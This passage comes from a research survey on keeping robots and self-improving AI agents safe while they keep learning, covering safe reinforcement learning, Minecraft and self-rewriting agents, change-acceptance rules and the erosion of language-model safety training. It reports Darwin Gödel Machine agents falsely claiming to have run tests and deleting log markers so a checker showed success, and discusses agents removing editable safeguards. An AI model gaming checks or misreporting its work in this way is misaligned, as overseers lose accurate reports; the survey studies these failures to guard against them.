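| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

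On the cheetah, Safe EWC broke the speed limit least and forgot much less than CPO, while earning slightly more reward. Experience replay forgot even less, but mainly because it had learned so little. Its cheetah also ran slowly, so it seldom broke the speed limit.

Safety and memory are less opposed than CPO's high forgetting suggests. CPPO-PID also kept costs low, and it forgot no more than plain PPO. Besides treating safety differently from the other methods, CPO builds on a different learning algorithm, and on the cheetah it used a larger network and a higher learning rate. Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO forgot more on the ant partly because it learned faster and so had more to lose.

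Safe EWC did even better on the ant, where its cost was 312 against CPO's 886, with almost the same reward. Most methods forgot very little on this robot because the ants were still improving late in the sequence, and practice with some legs missing helped them walk when other legs were missing.

On the arm, Safe EWC had about a third of CPO's cost but succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for CPO. Most of this apparent safety came from not completing the tasks. Safe EWC had low costs on the tap and drawer tasks, but it succeeded on only 3% of attempts at the tap and none at the drawer. On the button task, where it succeeded 39% of the time, its cost was 42,172, about five times CPO's. Plain PPO, which took no account of the mug, pushed the button every time with a cost of only 4,296.

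The size of the penalty probably explains much of this failure. On the cheetah, each step above the speed limit reduces the reward by 5. Ignoring the deduction for effort, breaking the limit increases the reward only if the cheetah can run faster than about 8.2 metres per second. On the arm, the researchers applied the same multiplier to the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side reduces the reward by 450 at every step. After knocking the mug over a few times, the arm may learn to stay away from it, even though its goal is on the other side.

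The cost limit may also have been too strict. Coursey and colleagues set it at 25 for every robot, explaining that tilting the mug by 25 degrees should be acceptable. But they define the limit as applying to the total cost over a run, so tilting the mug by one degree for 26 of the 500 steps exceeds it. This may be why PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID hardly ever succeeded.

### Why violations jump when the task changes

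When the arm moved from the tap to the button, CPO's cost rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It rose again on the second visit to the button, which CPO had already learned to push. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot how to stay within the limit once the reward changed. They also saw violations increase at the start of new tasks on the cheetah, under every method they compared there.

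CPO predicts costs from the current policy's recent runs. Just after a task switch, all of those runs come from the old task, so CPO predicts poorly what will tip the mug on the way to the button. It then has to exceed the limit for a while before it can learn to stay within it.

Averages over a long training period can hide these jumps. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a robot immediately after each update, under old conditions as well as new ones. They also conclude from these experiments that an agent can maintain its performance on a task while becoming less safe.

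### Letting a network forget unsafe weights

Cost-Fisher EWC is meant to make a network safe through selective forgetting. It estimates a weight's importance by averaging squared gradients over samples of the robot's behaviour, multiplying each sample's contribution by 1/(c + 1), where c is the sample's cost. Weights that mattered mainly during unsafe behaviour are therefore less protected from change.

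The method did not make the robots safe. On the cheetah, its cost was 6,294, close to PPO+EWC's 6,423, and on the ant it had the highest cost of all. Nothing in the method pushes the unprotected weights towards safe behaviour. Training changes them to raise the reward, and these robots earn more reward by going faster.

The formula is also weak on the cheetah and the ant, where a sample's cost is either 0 or 1, because an unsafe sample still counts half as much as a safe one. If the robot breaks the speed limit throughout the sampled run, every weight's importance halves, and the method becomes ordinary EWC at half strength.

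Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The cheetah's cost went back up from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms in the loss. However, the reported reward, forgetting and cost match PPO+EWC's to the last digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. This would happen if the program added the recorded cost as a fixed number, because a term that doesn't depend on the weights raises the loss without changing its gradient.

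### How far the results go

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) describes a smaller pilot by the same group, which compared CPO, PPO+EWC and Safe EWC on the cheetah and the ant. The researchers removed legs because, after milder changes in mass or friction, the robot could learn one policy that worked in every condition, so it did not need continual learning. They chose the multiplier of 5 by dividing PPO+EWC's highest reward by its highest cost.

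The pilot showed the same broad pattern. On the intact cheetah, CPO lost 47% of its reward between visits and Safe EWC lost 20%, with costs of 787 and 680 respectively. But some detailed results differed between the studies. On the cheetah without a front leg, Safe EWC's cost was 17 and CPO's was 630 in the pilot. In the later study, Safe EWC's was 359 and CPO's was 39. The researchers had tuned the methods differently in the two studies, but the reversal also suggests that five seeds are too few to rank methods on a single task.

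The averages also have wide spreads. Safe EWC's cost on the cheetah was 393 ± 452, though part of that spread reflects differences between tasks, since the figure combines tasks and seeds. The difference from CPO is clearer on the intact cheetah alone, where Safe EWC's cost was 433 ± 138 and CPO's was 832 ± 89.

The researchers signalled every task change to the learner, so the experiments don't test how well the methods work when they must detect a change themselves. EWC in particular needs this signal, because at the end of each task it records which weights were important. Coursey and colleagues expect gradual changes to require less adaptation but to be harder to detect.

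Each robot had only three tasks, so the list of constraints soon stopped growing. The task sequences were also short for a test of plasticity. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, a simulated ant trained with PPO failed completely only after 20 million steps, whereas the ant here trained for 8 million. These results apply to a robot that returns to a few familiar conditions, but they do not show whether it could keep learning new skills indefinitely under the same limits.

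### An early method with exact limits

The first lifelong reinforcement learning method with safety constraints was stricter than most of these eight. Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, gave every task a safe region, which is a set of linear inequalities on the numbers that define the policy. Their learner works in two steps:

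1. Update the policies to improve performance, ignoring the constraints.
2. Move them to the closest point at which the policies for all tasks so far are in their safe regions.

Suppose a policy has two numbers, a and b, and is safe whenever a + b is at most 2. If the first step leads to a = 3 and b = 1, which is unsafe, the second step moves the policy back within the limit, to a = 2 and b = 0. The tasks share a store of knowledge, and each task's policy combines items from it in its own way, so what the learner discovers on one task can help it on another.

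Bou Ammar and colleagues prove that the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed solution satisfying the constraints, grows no faster than √R over R rounds. The bound on the average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, falling tenfold between 100 and 10,000 rounds. The proof replaces each task's loss with a straight-line approximation.

The researchers tested the method on simulated springs, carts balancing poles, and quadrotor drones, with ten versions of each. On the quadrotor, the learner had a safe policy after observing a task once, while two methods without constraints needed 545 and 510 observations to reach the safe region. This comparison mostly confirms that the second step works, since the other methods had no information about where the safe region was. The researchers also tested learning a sequence of tasks separately from learning under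 constraints. The robots learned their sequences without constraints, and the plots of constrained learning on the springs and carts came from repeating the same task in every round.

The method requires someone to define the safe region in terms of the policy's parameters. An engineer might manage this for a simple controller with a few adjustable settings, but nobody knows which inequalities on a neural network's weights would keep a mug upright.

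### Hard limits in changing conditions

Later researchers have instead applied hard limits to the robot's actions. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) trained a simulated car to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. A safety filter replaces any action that would break a limit. The goal of avoiding collisions stays fixed, but the filter adjusts the detailed limits, for example by requiring a larger gap in dense traffic. It tightens them further if it predicts conditions will change faster than the car can adapt.

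The filter also turns an overall safety budget into a limit for each step. In the simplest version, it divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps to go, the limit is 0.1 per step. If the car uses half the budget in the first ten steps, the limit drops to about 0.056.

Under large changes in conditions, the car averaged 165.1 violations without constraints, 4.76 with fixed limits and 1.55 with adaptive limits. The corresponding rewards were 177.6, 119.5 and 109.7. Fixed limits accounted for most of the reduction in violations. Adapting them removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations but lowered reward by a further 8%. Some violations remained because the safety guarantee holds only if the filter identifies the conditions correctly and a safe action exists.

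The study also doesn't test unannounced change, because the filter reads the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. It supports adjusting detailed limits while keeping the goal fixed, but it doesn't show that a learner can do so while retaining old skills, because Tomashevskiy didn't measure forgetting.

A filter can give a stronger guarantee if its designer knows how the robot's world behaves. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) need only a set of possible probabilities for the outcomes of each action. They prove that their filter permits all policies that are safe across the whole set, and only those. In principle, the set could include a robot with a missing leg, but a policy would then have to be safe both with and without the leg, which might leave the robot little freedom to move. In *ProSh* (2025), Hamel-De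 le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli instead learn to estimate future safety costs, and keep the expected cost during training below a bound that depends on the estimate's accuracy. A broken leg could make that estimate wrong when the robot needs it.

Some of this work has been tested on physical robots. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to move an industrial arm to four targets without turning its joints too far, then adapted it on the real arm to one target at a time. Their method uses a cost to measure unsafe movement. When the cost is clearly too high, the method updates the policy only to reduce it, and when the cost is clearly low, only to raise the reward. In between, it pursues both goals and removes the parts of each gradient that conflict with the other.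 Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects the policy learned in simulation, while the estimates of reward and cost keep adapting. They report that the arm adapted without catastrophic forgetting and with little risk to safety. However, the test was much shorter than a robot's working life, with 100 runs of at most ten seconds for each target, or about 17 minutes of movement.

If a robot keeps learning, small risks add up over its lifetime. Zhou and colleagues point out that the total risk is at most the sum of the risk bounds for each round of learning, even if the rounds are not independent. The sum stays below 5% forever if the bound starts at 2.5% and halves every round, but by the twentieth round the permitted risk is about one in 21 million. The sum has to include trials of policies that the robot later rejects, because restoring an earlier policy doesn't repair whatever the robot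 broke while trying the new one.

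## Experiments with agents built to keep making discoveries

A simulated cheetah that keeps losing and regaining the same two legs will eventually run out of things to learn. Other researchers have tried to avoid this by building agents that generate their own tasks, explore a large world or rewrite their own code. Nobody has yet shown that such an agent can learn without levelling off. In the experiments so far, either progress slowed or the run ended too soon to tell.

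### Tasks that stay within reach

An agent learns little from a task it always solves or never solves. POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, therefore developed tasks and agents together. It paired simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses and made new courses by slightly altering old ones. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tried walkers on each other's courses, because practice on one course was sometimes the best preparation for another.

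The courses became harder, but they had only a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps, stumps and steps. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies, notes that POET still had a preset goal, completing the course, and that the basic ingredients of its world never changed. POET also trained a separate walker for each course, so no single walker had to remember how to cross them all.

DeepMind's XLand (2021), a simulated 3D world of games, also selected training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, but each agent had to play a huge range of games. The novelty of AdA, its 2023 successor, levelled off after about a month, and a longer run wouldn't have enlarged its network or range of tasks. Neither POET nor XLand had explicit limits on behaviour that the agents had to preserve.

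### Voyager's library of skills

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a language-model agent that plays Minecraft. In this game, players gather materials, avoid monsters and make better and better tools, from wood to stone, iron and diamond. Voyager learns in a loop:

1. A language model looks at the agent's surroundings, its belongings and its past successes and failures, and proposes a goal, such as making a stone pickaxe.
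2. The system finds stored programs whose descriptions resemble the goal. The model then writes a new program, which can call the old ones.
3. The program runs in the game, and the model revises it in response to errors and to what happened.
4. In a separate step, the model checks whether the agent has reached the goal. If so, the program joins the library. If several attempts fail, the system moves on to another goal.

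Skills build on each other. For example, a program for smelting iron can call an older one for mining coal. The model's weights never change, and writing a new program doesn't alter the code of existing ones, so Voyager avoids catastrophic forgetting in its usual form. But Voyager can still fail to find an old program when it needs one, and the check in step 4 covers only the new goal.

### Thirty days in Minecraft

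In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from each other and set their own goals, with no separate module to propose goals. Three agents play in separate copies of the same world. Each morning an agent chooses a goal, and the system retrieves related knowledge from the agent's own store and the group's. The agent then acts by writing short programs. At dawn the game pauses while the model sorts the day's events into private memories, such as where the agent left a chest, and lessons that any agent could use.

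Every two days, the model merges the agents' written lessons into the shared store, combining duplicates and resolving contradictions. The other agents receive programs unchanged, and only the agent that wrote a program can revise or withdraw it.

Each run lasted 30 game days, or ten hours of play at Minecraft's normal speed. The hardest milestone was entering the Nether, a dangerous second world. To get there, an agent must use a diamond pickaxe to mine obsidian, which forms when water meets lava, and build a portal from it. The table shows results with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for ten groups of three agents per method. Echo, another Minecraft agent, invents new tasks by analogy with ones it has completed. The control had the same model but no lasting memory or library. A death counts as repeated if it has the same cause as an earlier one and happens within 16 blocks of the agent's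 previous death.

| Method | Deaths per agent | Repeated deaths per agent | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian | Agents that entered the Nether |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voyager | 228.9 | 203.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 73.6 | 53.1 | 26 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Control | 27.9 | 15.1 | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 7.4 | 24 of 30 | 6 | 4 |

The comparison with Voyager is weak evidence. Yuan and colleagues re-implemented Voyager for a new model and interface, and it did far worse than a control that remembered almost nothing from day to day. Either the design or the re-implementation was probably poorly suited to these conditions.

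OpenKAGE agents obtained obsidian with all four models and entered the Nether with three, while none of the 120 control agents did either. Deaths were also lower than in the control with every model. But repeated deaths hardly changed with GLM-5.3, at 16.9 compared with 17.4 in the control. Fewer OpenKAGE agents than control agents reached diamond tools with hy4-preview (13 compared with 29) and Kimi-K3 (10 compared with 15).

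The experiment doesn't show which part of OpenKAGE helped. Groups with the full system obtained obsidian in four of ten runs, and groups missing any one of the private memories, the shareable lessons or the retrieval method never did. When ten full-system runs are compared with ten runs of a reduced version, chance alone would put all four successes in the full-system runs about 4% of the time, and the researchers made several such comparisons. Agents without private memories died least, 11.6 times on average. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs per condition are too few to settle which component matters. Every run used the same world seed, the number that determines the map, so some of the "transferable" lessons may work only on that map.

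The knowledge did help other agents. A new group running a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash, started with the knowledge that a DeepSeek group had built up in 30 days. Seven of the nine agents in the new group found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without this knowledge, and deaths per agent fell from 25.7 to 19.7.

The library available to each agent grew almost steadily, to about 132 programs by day 30. This shows that the agents kept writing programs, but not that they kept becoming more capable. Yuan and colleagues use "open-ended" to mean only that there is no preset endpoint, and they measured milestones, not novelty or the bit-equivalent of what the agents earned. In a longer run with the weaker model, agents first obtained obsidian on day 54, so progress can continue well past day 30, although Minecraft has a limited number of milestones.

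### From proofs to tests

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Voyager can extend its library but can't rewrite the procedure by which it learns. But the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, can rewrite any of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that the change is more useful, by its own measure of utility, than continuing to search.

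Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that such a proof can allow for uncertain outcomes. In practice, it is hard to model the system accurately enough and then to find a proof. For example, a new testing tool that seems certain to help a coding agent can confuse it in some settings, and no known method could prove in advance whether the tool will help.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, introduced, replaces the proof with tests. It starts with one simple coding agent, built around a language model with frozen weights, and repeats these steps:

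1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours high scorers with few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on 50 more if it passes. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents face 200 tasks in all.
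4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had discovered, for example, how to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and how to make several attempts and choose the best. The scores are dated because the models behind these agents are now old, but the improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

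Without the archive, when the system kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later progress harder. Two of the final agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A constraint that each agent must score at least as well as its parent would have ruled out this line. Some constraints on performance can therefore block a route to a much better agent, although the dips could be partly noise because there were so few test tasks.

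A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agent would keep improving in a longer one. The frozen model probably limits how far the agent can improve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that changes to an agent's harness (the instructions, tools and code around its model) can't take the agent beyond the model's own capabilities.

The researchers also found a clear case of gaming, which Sakana AI, one of the organisations involved, described when it announced the system in 2025. Some agents had reported running software tests that they had never run. The researchers asked the system to fix this, and scored each variant with a program that looked for special markers in its logs. In some cases the system removed the markers, despite an instruction not to, so the program reported success. The scoring program was intact, but the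 agent could edit the evidence that the program relied on.

### Rewriting the procedure for improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure still turns test results into instructions for the next change. The procedure is specific to coding, where an agent that gets better at the test tasks also gets better at editing itself. Improving at poetry wouldn't have this effect.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program, all of which the agent can edit. They tested the design on several kinds of task:

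- On Polyglot, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.
- In predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, accuracy reached 71%, compared with 63% for an agent that people had designed. The starting score was 0%, but only because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format.
- In designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The test asked for a reward that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, and most of the resulting robots jumped, although the agents had practised only on rewards for walking.

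Among other things, the agents wrote themselves tools for tracking performance and keeping notes. One agent wrote in its notes that its previous change had gone too far. The resulting version accepted 94% of the papers, and its accuracy had dropped to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier.

To test whether the agents had become better at improving, the researchers gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Agents from earlier runs raised the score from 0 to 0.63 within 50 rounds, while the original agent made no progress in a typical run. Transferring only the part that proposes changes gave nearly the same result, 0.62, so the ability to improve had carried over.

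The researchers froze the part that proposes changes for the 50-round test, then let it keep changing for 200 rounds. Agents from earlier runs reached 0.64 and the original agent reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Earlier learning had provided a head start, but there was no clear sign that it made later learning faster and faster. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

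### What these systems preserved

None of these four systems had to satisfy a full set of constraints on old skills and behaviour.

| System | What had to survive a change | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voyager | The code of skills already in the library | Whether the newest program reached its goal |
| OpenKAGE | Programs, unless their author revised or withdrew them | Deaths, milestones and how often programs ran without an error |
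| Darwin Gödel Machine | The ability to run and to edit code | That ability in every new agent, and its total score |
| Hyperagents | The fixed scoring and (in the main experiments) the rule for choosing parents | Scores on each kind of task, with separate tasks for the final test |

A total score can hide losses on old tasks, as it did in Shen and colleagues' language models.

Both self-rewriting systems ran under strict time limits in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, and people monitored the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no evidence of malicious behaviour, but the experiments didn't measure whether a commitment such as honesty survived 80 rounds. In the Hyperagents experiments, the agents had no access to the final test tasks. The paper notes that this prevents agents from seeing the answers, but not from gaming the scores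 used during the run.

### Deciding which changes to accept

Test scores are noisy. An agent that solves half of all tasks on average will usually score between 37% and 63% on a sample of 60. The Darwin Gödel Machine can tolerate a few lucky scores because it keeps the older agents. A deployed system normally runs one version at a time, so a harmful change affects every later task and the agent that proposes the next change.

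Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared rules for accepting changes that agents made to their own harnesses. The agents rewrote their harnesses for 30 rounds on three sets of tasks, two on answering questions and one on coding. The researchers used two models and ran each combination five times. The table gives averages of their results.

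| Rule | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that didn't help | Helpful changes accepted | Largest fall, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% | 5.0 |
| PACE (tests each change separately) | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| SGM-H (limits the chance of any error in the whole run) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST (limits the share of bad changes) | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% | 0.05 |

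TRUST, the researchers' own rule, rejected about six out of seven helpful changes and still finished at least as well as the rule that accepted any change that raised the score. Its 1.2-point lead could be due to chance. A few large improvements accounted for most of the gain, so constraining what an agent accepts did not measurably reduce performance over 30 rounds.

TRUST treats a test as a series of bets. It starts with evidence of 1 for a change and multiplies that by a factor after each task. With a small stake, the factor might be 1.12 if the new version succeeds where the old one fails, 0.9 in the reverse case and 1.01 for a tie. TRUST accepts the change if the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the risk it has assigned to that test. At α = 0.05, the evidence must reach 20. Because TRUST limits the share of accepted changes that are bad rather than their number, each acceptance lets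 it assign more risk to later tests.

Its formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings in this experiment, it ensures that on average no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower the true score by ten points or more. This relies on an assumption about how much reusing test tasks biases the scores. Ten changes that each lowered the score by five points would lower it by 50 points in total, yet none would count as an error. Wu and colleagues mention that this gradual decline is known as "bio-creep" in research on medical software. An agent could lose a core commitment in the same way if each test compared it only with the previous version. Limiting how far the agent could drift from the original version would prevent this.

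### When caution stops improvement

Wu and colleagues set a stricter standard that limits the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. They divide a lifetime risk δ among the tests, and one of their schedules gives test k a share of δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 5%, the first test has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a useless change, and the tenth at most 0.045%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are.

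In a test where the true answer was known, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. A rule that relied on a quick check of eight tasks made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the lifetime limit, no run made a harmful change, and the final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick check. However, the limit required about nine times as many evaluations, and a simpler rule that tested each change at the 5% level did just as well with fewer evaluations.

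The lifetime limit makes improvements harder to accept as the agent continues. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues calculated that a modest improvement would have a 29% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance at the level reserved for the tenth test, with the same maximum number of observations. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, SGM-H accepted only three changes across all its runs, and an alternative version accepted none.

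Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with a lifetime limit δ will eventually stop accepting changes. Suppose that no possible test result is more than B times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. A test that accepts useless changes with probability α then accepts real improvements with probability at most Bα. The expected number of changes the agent ever accepts is therefore at most Bδ. For example, if B is 1,000 and δ is 5%, the expected number is at most 50, even if the agent runs forever and every proposal is good.

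B can be enormous, so the proof doesn't predict when an agent will stall. An agent can also escape the limit by gathering more and more evidence for each new change. But the proof means that a fixed amount of testing per change may not be enough for both endless improvement and a lifetime guarantee. A constraint that can tolerate an occasional error, such as a minimum score on an old skill, doesn't need this guarantee, but a core commitment may need it if a single bad change could do permanent damage.

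Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, found another way that caution can stop improvement. Their rule requires a change to gain more on tasks the agent has been failing than it could lose on tasks it has been solving. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and the rule allows its success rate on the other 80% to shift by five points on average. In the worst case, that shift lowers the overall success rate by four points, so gains on the failed tasks must add more than four points to it.

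When the agent fails only 4% of its tasks, the possible loss is 4.8 points, but fixing every failure would gain only 4 points. The rule therefore rejects every change, even one that loses nothing. Cai and colleagues can lower this threshold by measuring how much each change actually loses. But as the room for improvement shrinks, gains become harder to distinguish from noise. In the worst case, halving that room at least doubles the minimum number of test runs.

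Their experiment also shows that a stalled agent may still be producing good ideas. A model proposed 288 changes to an agent that solved data-science problems. In repeated tests on separate tasks, about a third of the changes appeared to meet the researchers' targets for improving on failed tasks and preserving earlier successes. Only two passed the original validation, which used too few tasks to confirm the others.

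### When the test can change

All of these guarantees assume that the test stays the same. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluator drift" for a change in the criteria for judging updates. They distinguish it from bias in a fixed test, which can also repeatedly favour bad changes.

Suppose a coding agent completes 80% of its tasks and never exceeds its permissions. A new version completes 90% but exceeds its permissions on 30% of tasks. If the test subtracts half a point for each violation, the new version scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 and the old one 0.8, so the system rejects the new version. If an earlier update had reduced the penalty to 0.2, the new version would score 0.84 and replace the old one. The recorded score would rise even though the agent had started exceeding its permissions.

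Drift can feed on itself. If a system revises its test using outputs that the test has already approved, the test's blind spots can get worse with each round. Gong and colleagues recommend measuring the change in risk with a fixed reference test:

change in risk = risk of the new version − risk of the old version,

with the same test and the same environment for both. In the example, a reference test that counts violations would show a rise of 30 percentage points, whatever had happened to the penalty. When a test has to change, developers can score the same versions with both the old test and the new one to find out how much of the apparent progress comes from the test.

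A statistical limit on errors can't correct for changes to the test. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the test, its data and the record of the risk already spent in a protected layer the agent can't rewrite. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) likewise recommends keeping safeguards outside the code the agent can edit, because the agent might otherwise remove them. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows some changes to the test, but only when the test's results have diverged from those of a real-world evaluator.

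An agent that has mastered every task in a fixed test can't use that test to find further improvements. Hyperagents identifies its fixed tasks and scoring as obstacles to unbounded progress, and suggests letting the system change both. Such a system could still preserve constraints if the tests of new skills grew while the tests of core commitments stayed outside the agent's control. PowerPlay, an earlier design that Gong and colleagues mention, did something similar for skills by setting itself new problems while preserving its solutions to old ones. If a system like this rechecked every old solution after each new one, its first 1,000 problems would require about 500,000 checks. Checking a fixed list of 50 commitments after each new solution would require only 50,000.

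A test of a commitment can stop working even if it is protected. When the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers from its logs, the test's code hadn't changed. Gong and colleagues also warn that an agent that revises how it generates changes may produce new kinds of change that the old safety tests don't cover. The developers would then have to write new tests for the same commitment and decide whether those tests still measure what the developers originally meant by it.

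## Experiments on language models whose safety training must survive further training

The agents that rewrote their own code did not change their models' weights, so the models' safety training stayed as it was. Safety training teaches a language model commitments such as refusing to help with serious crimes and not lying. The model stores these commitments in the same weights as its other abilities, so learning something new can weaken them. In the experiments below, researchers chose the new training data. Preserving the commitments would be harder in an agent that learns from whatever it encounters.

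### How new skills weaken old refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained chatbots on ordinary, harmless instruction data, and the chatbots became more willing to answer harmful requests. Their refusals weakened as a side effect, much as earlier networks lost old skills when trained on new tasks.

More recent work suggests that the damage depends on the kind of training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Behaviour on alignment tests kept drifting during supervised fine-tuning but stayed comparatively stable during reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving away from the original model, which may explain part of the difference. Stopping training early is unlikely to solve the problem, because much of the drift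 can happen before the model has learned the task.

The same study tried adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. Larger penalties generally led to less drift in both model families tested. But Luo and colleagues' models learned less with such a penalty, so the developer may have to choose between learning and preservation.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls safety the "highest priority invariant" and the model's identity as an AI assistant a second one. Reflection trains for both with examples and rewards, including conversations in which a user tries to change the model's identity. This training makes the desired behaviour more likely but doesn't prevent later updates from weakening it, so these invariants are closer to soft constraints than hard ones.

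### Protecting ability while a model learns safety

Forgetting also happens in the other direction, when safety training makes a model worse at answering factual questions or following instructions. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tried to reduce it with Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), which adapts the projection methods from continual learning:

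1. Choose small sets of examples that represent general ability. The main experiments used one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and 100 to 200 examples in each were enough.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set, and keep every safety step at right angles to these gradients.
3. Recompute the protected gradients every few steps, so that they don't go out of date.

The researchers tested OGPSA on two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights respectively. They first fine-tuned each model on safe answers, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

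| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: ordinary safety training | Qwen: OGPSA | Llama: before | Llama: ordinary safety training | Llama: OGPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

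OGPSA recovered nearly all of Qwen's lost ability to follow instructions and more than half of Llama's. But it protects ability, not safety, so a safety score can end up lower than it would under ordinary training. Llama's WildChat score was almost 14 points lower.

The headline result depends heavily on one test, SimpleQA. Sun and colleagues summarise ten tests by averaging the percentage change in each score from the original model. On this measure, OGPSA raised Qwen's average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 86% of that improvement comes from SimpleQA, where a rise of 2.5 points is a large percentage change because the original score was only 3.3%. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement, and the other nine tests got slightly worse overall. The researchers treat the individual scores as their main evidence.

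Recomputing the protected gradients was essential. When Qwen learned safety by preference optimisation alone, it scored 3.4% on SimpleQA if the researchers recomputed them every five steps, but 1.5% if they never did, which was no better than without protection. OGPSA also slows training. A fine-tuning run that normally took 1 hour 49 minutes took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, though it took 4 hours 5 minutes when the researchers mixed in 10,000 general examples instead.

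A lifelong agent would need the roles reversed, with gradients from safety examples protected while it learns a new skill. The mathematics would be the same, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this, and one of their comparisons suggests that protecting one behavior may do little to preserve another. Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA when they protected only helpfulness, compared with 1.6% without protection and 3.2% when they protected only truthfulness. Protecting only refusals might similarly fail to preserve honesty.

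### Learning one set of preferences after another

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, included safety among the things a model had to retain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six preference datasets, one after another. Each example in these datasets paired a preferred answer with a worse one. Two datasets concerned harmlessness, and the others covered following instructions, answering questions as people prefer, helpfulness and truthfulness. Their method, also called LifeAlign, protects earlier learning in three ways.

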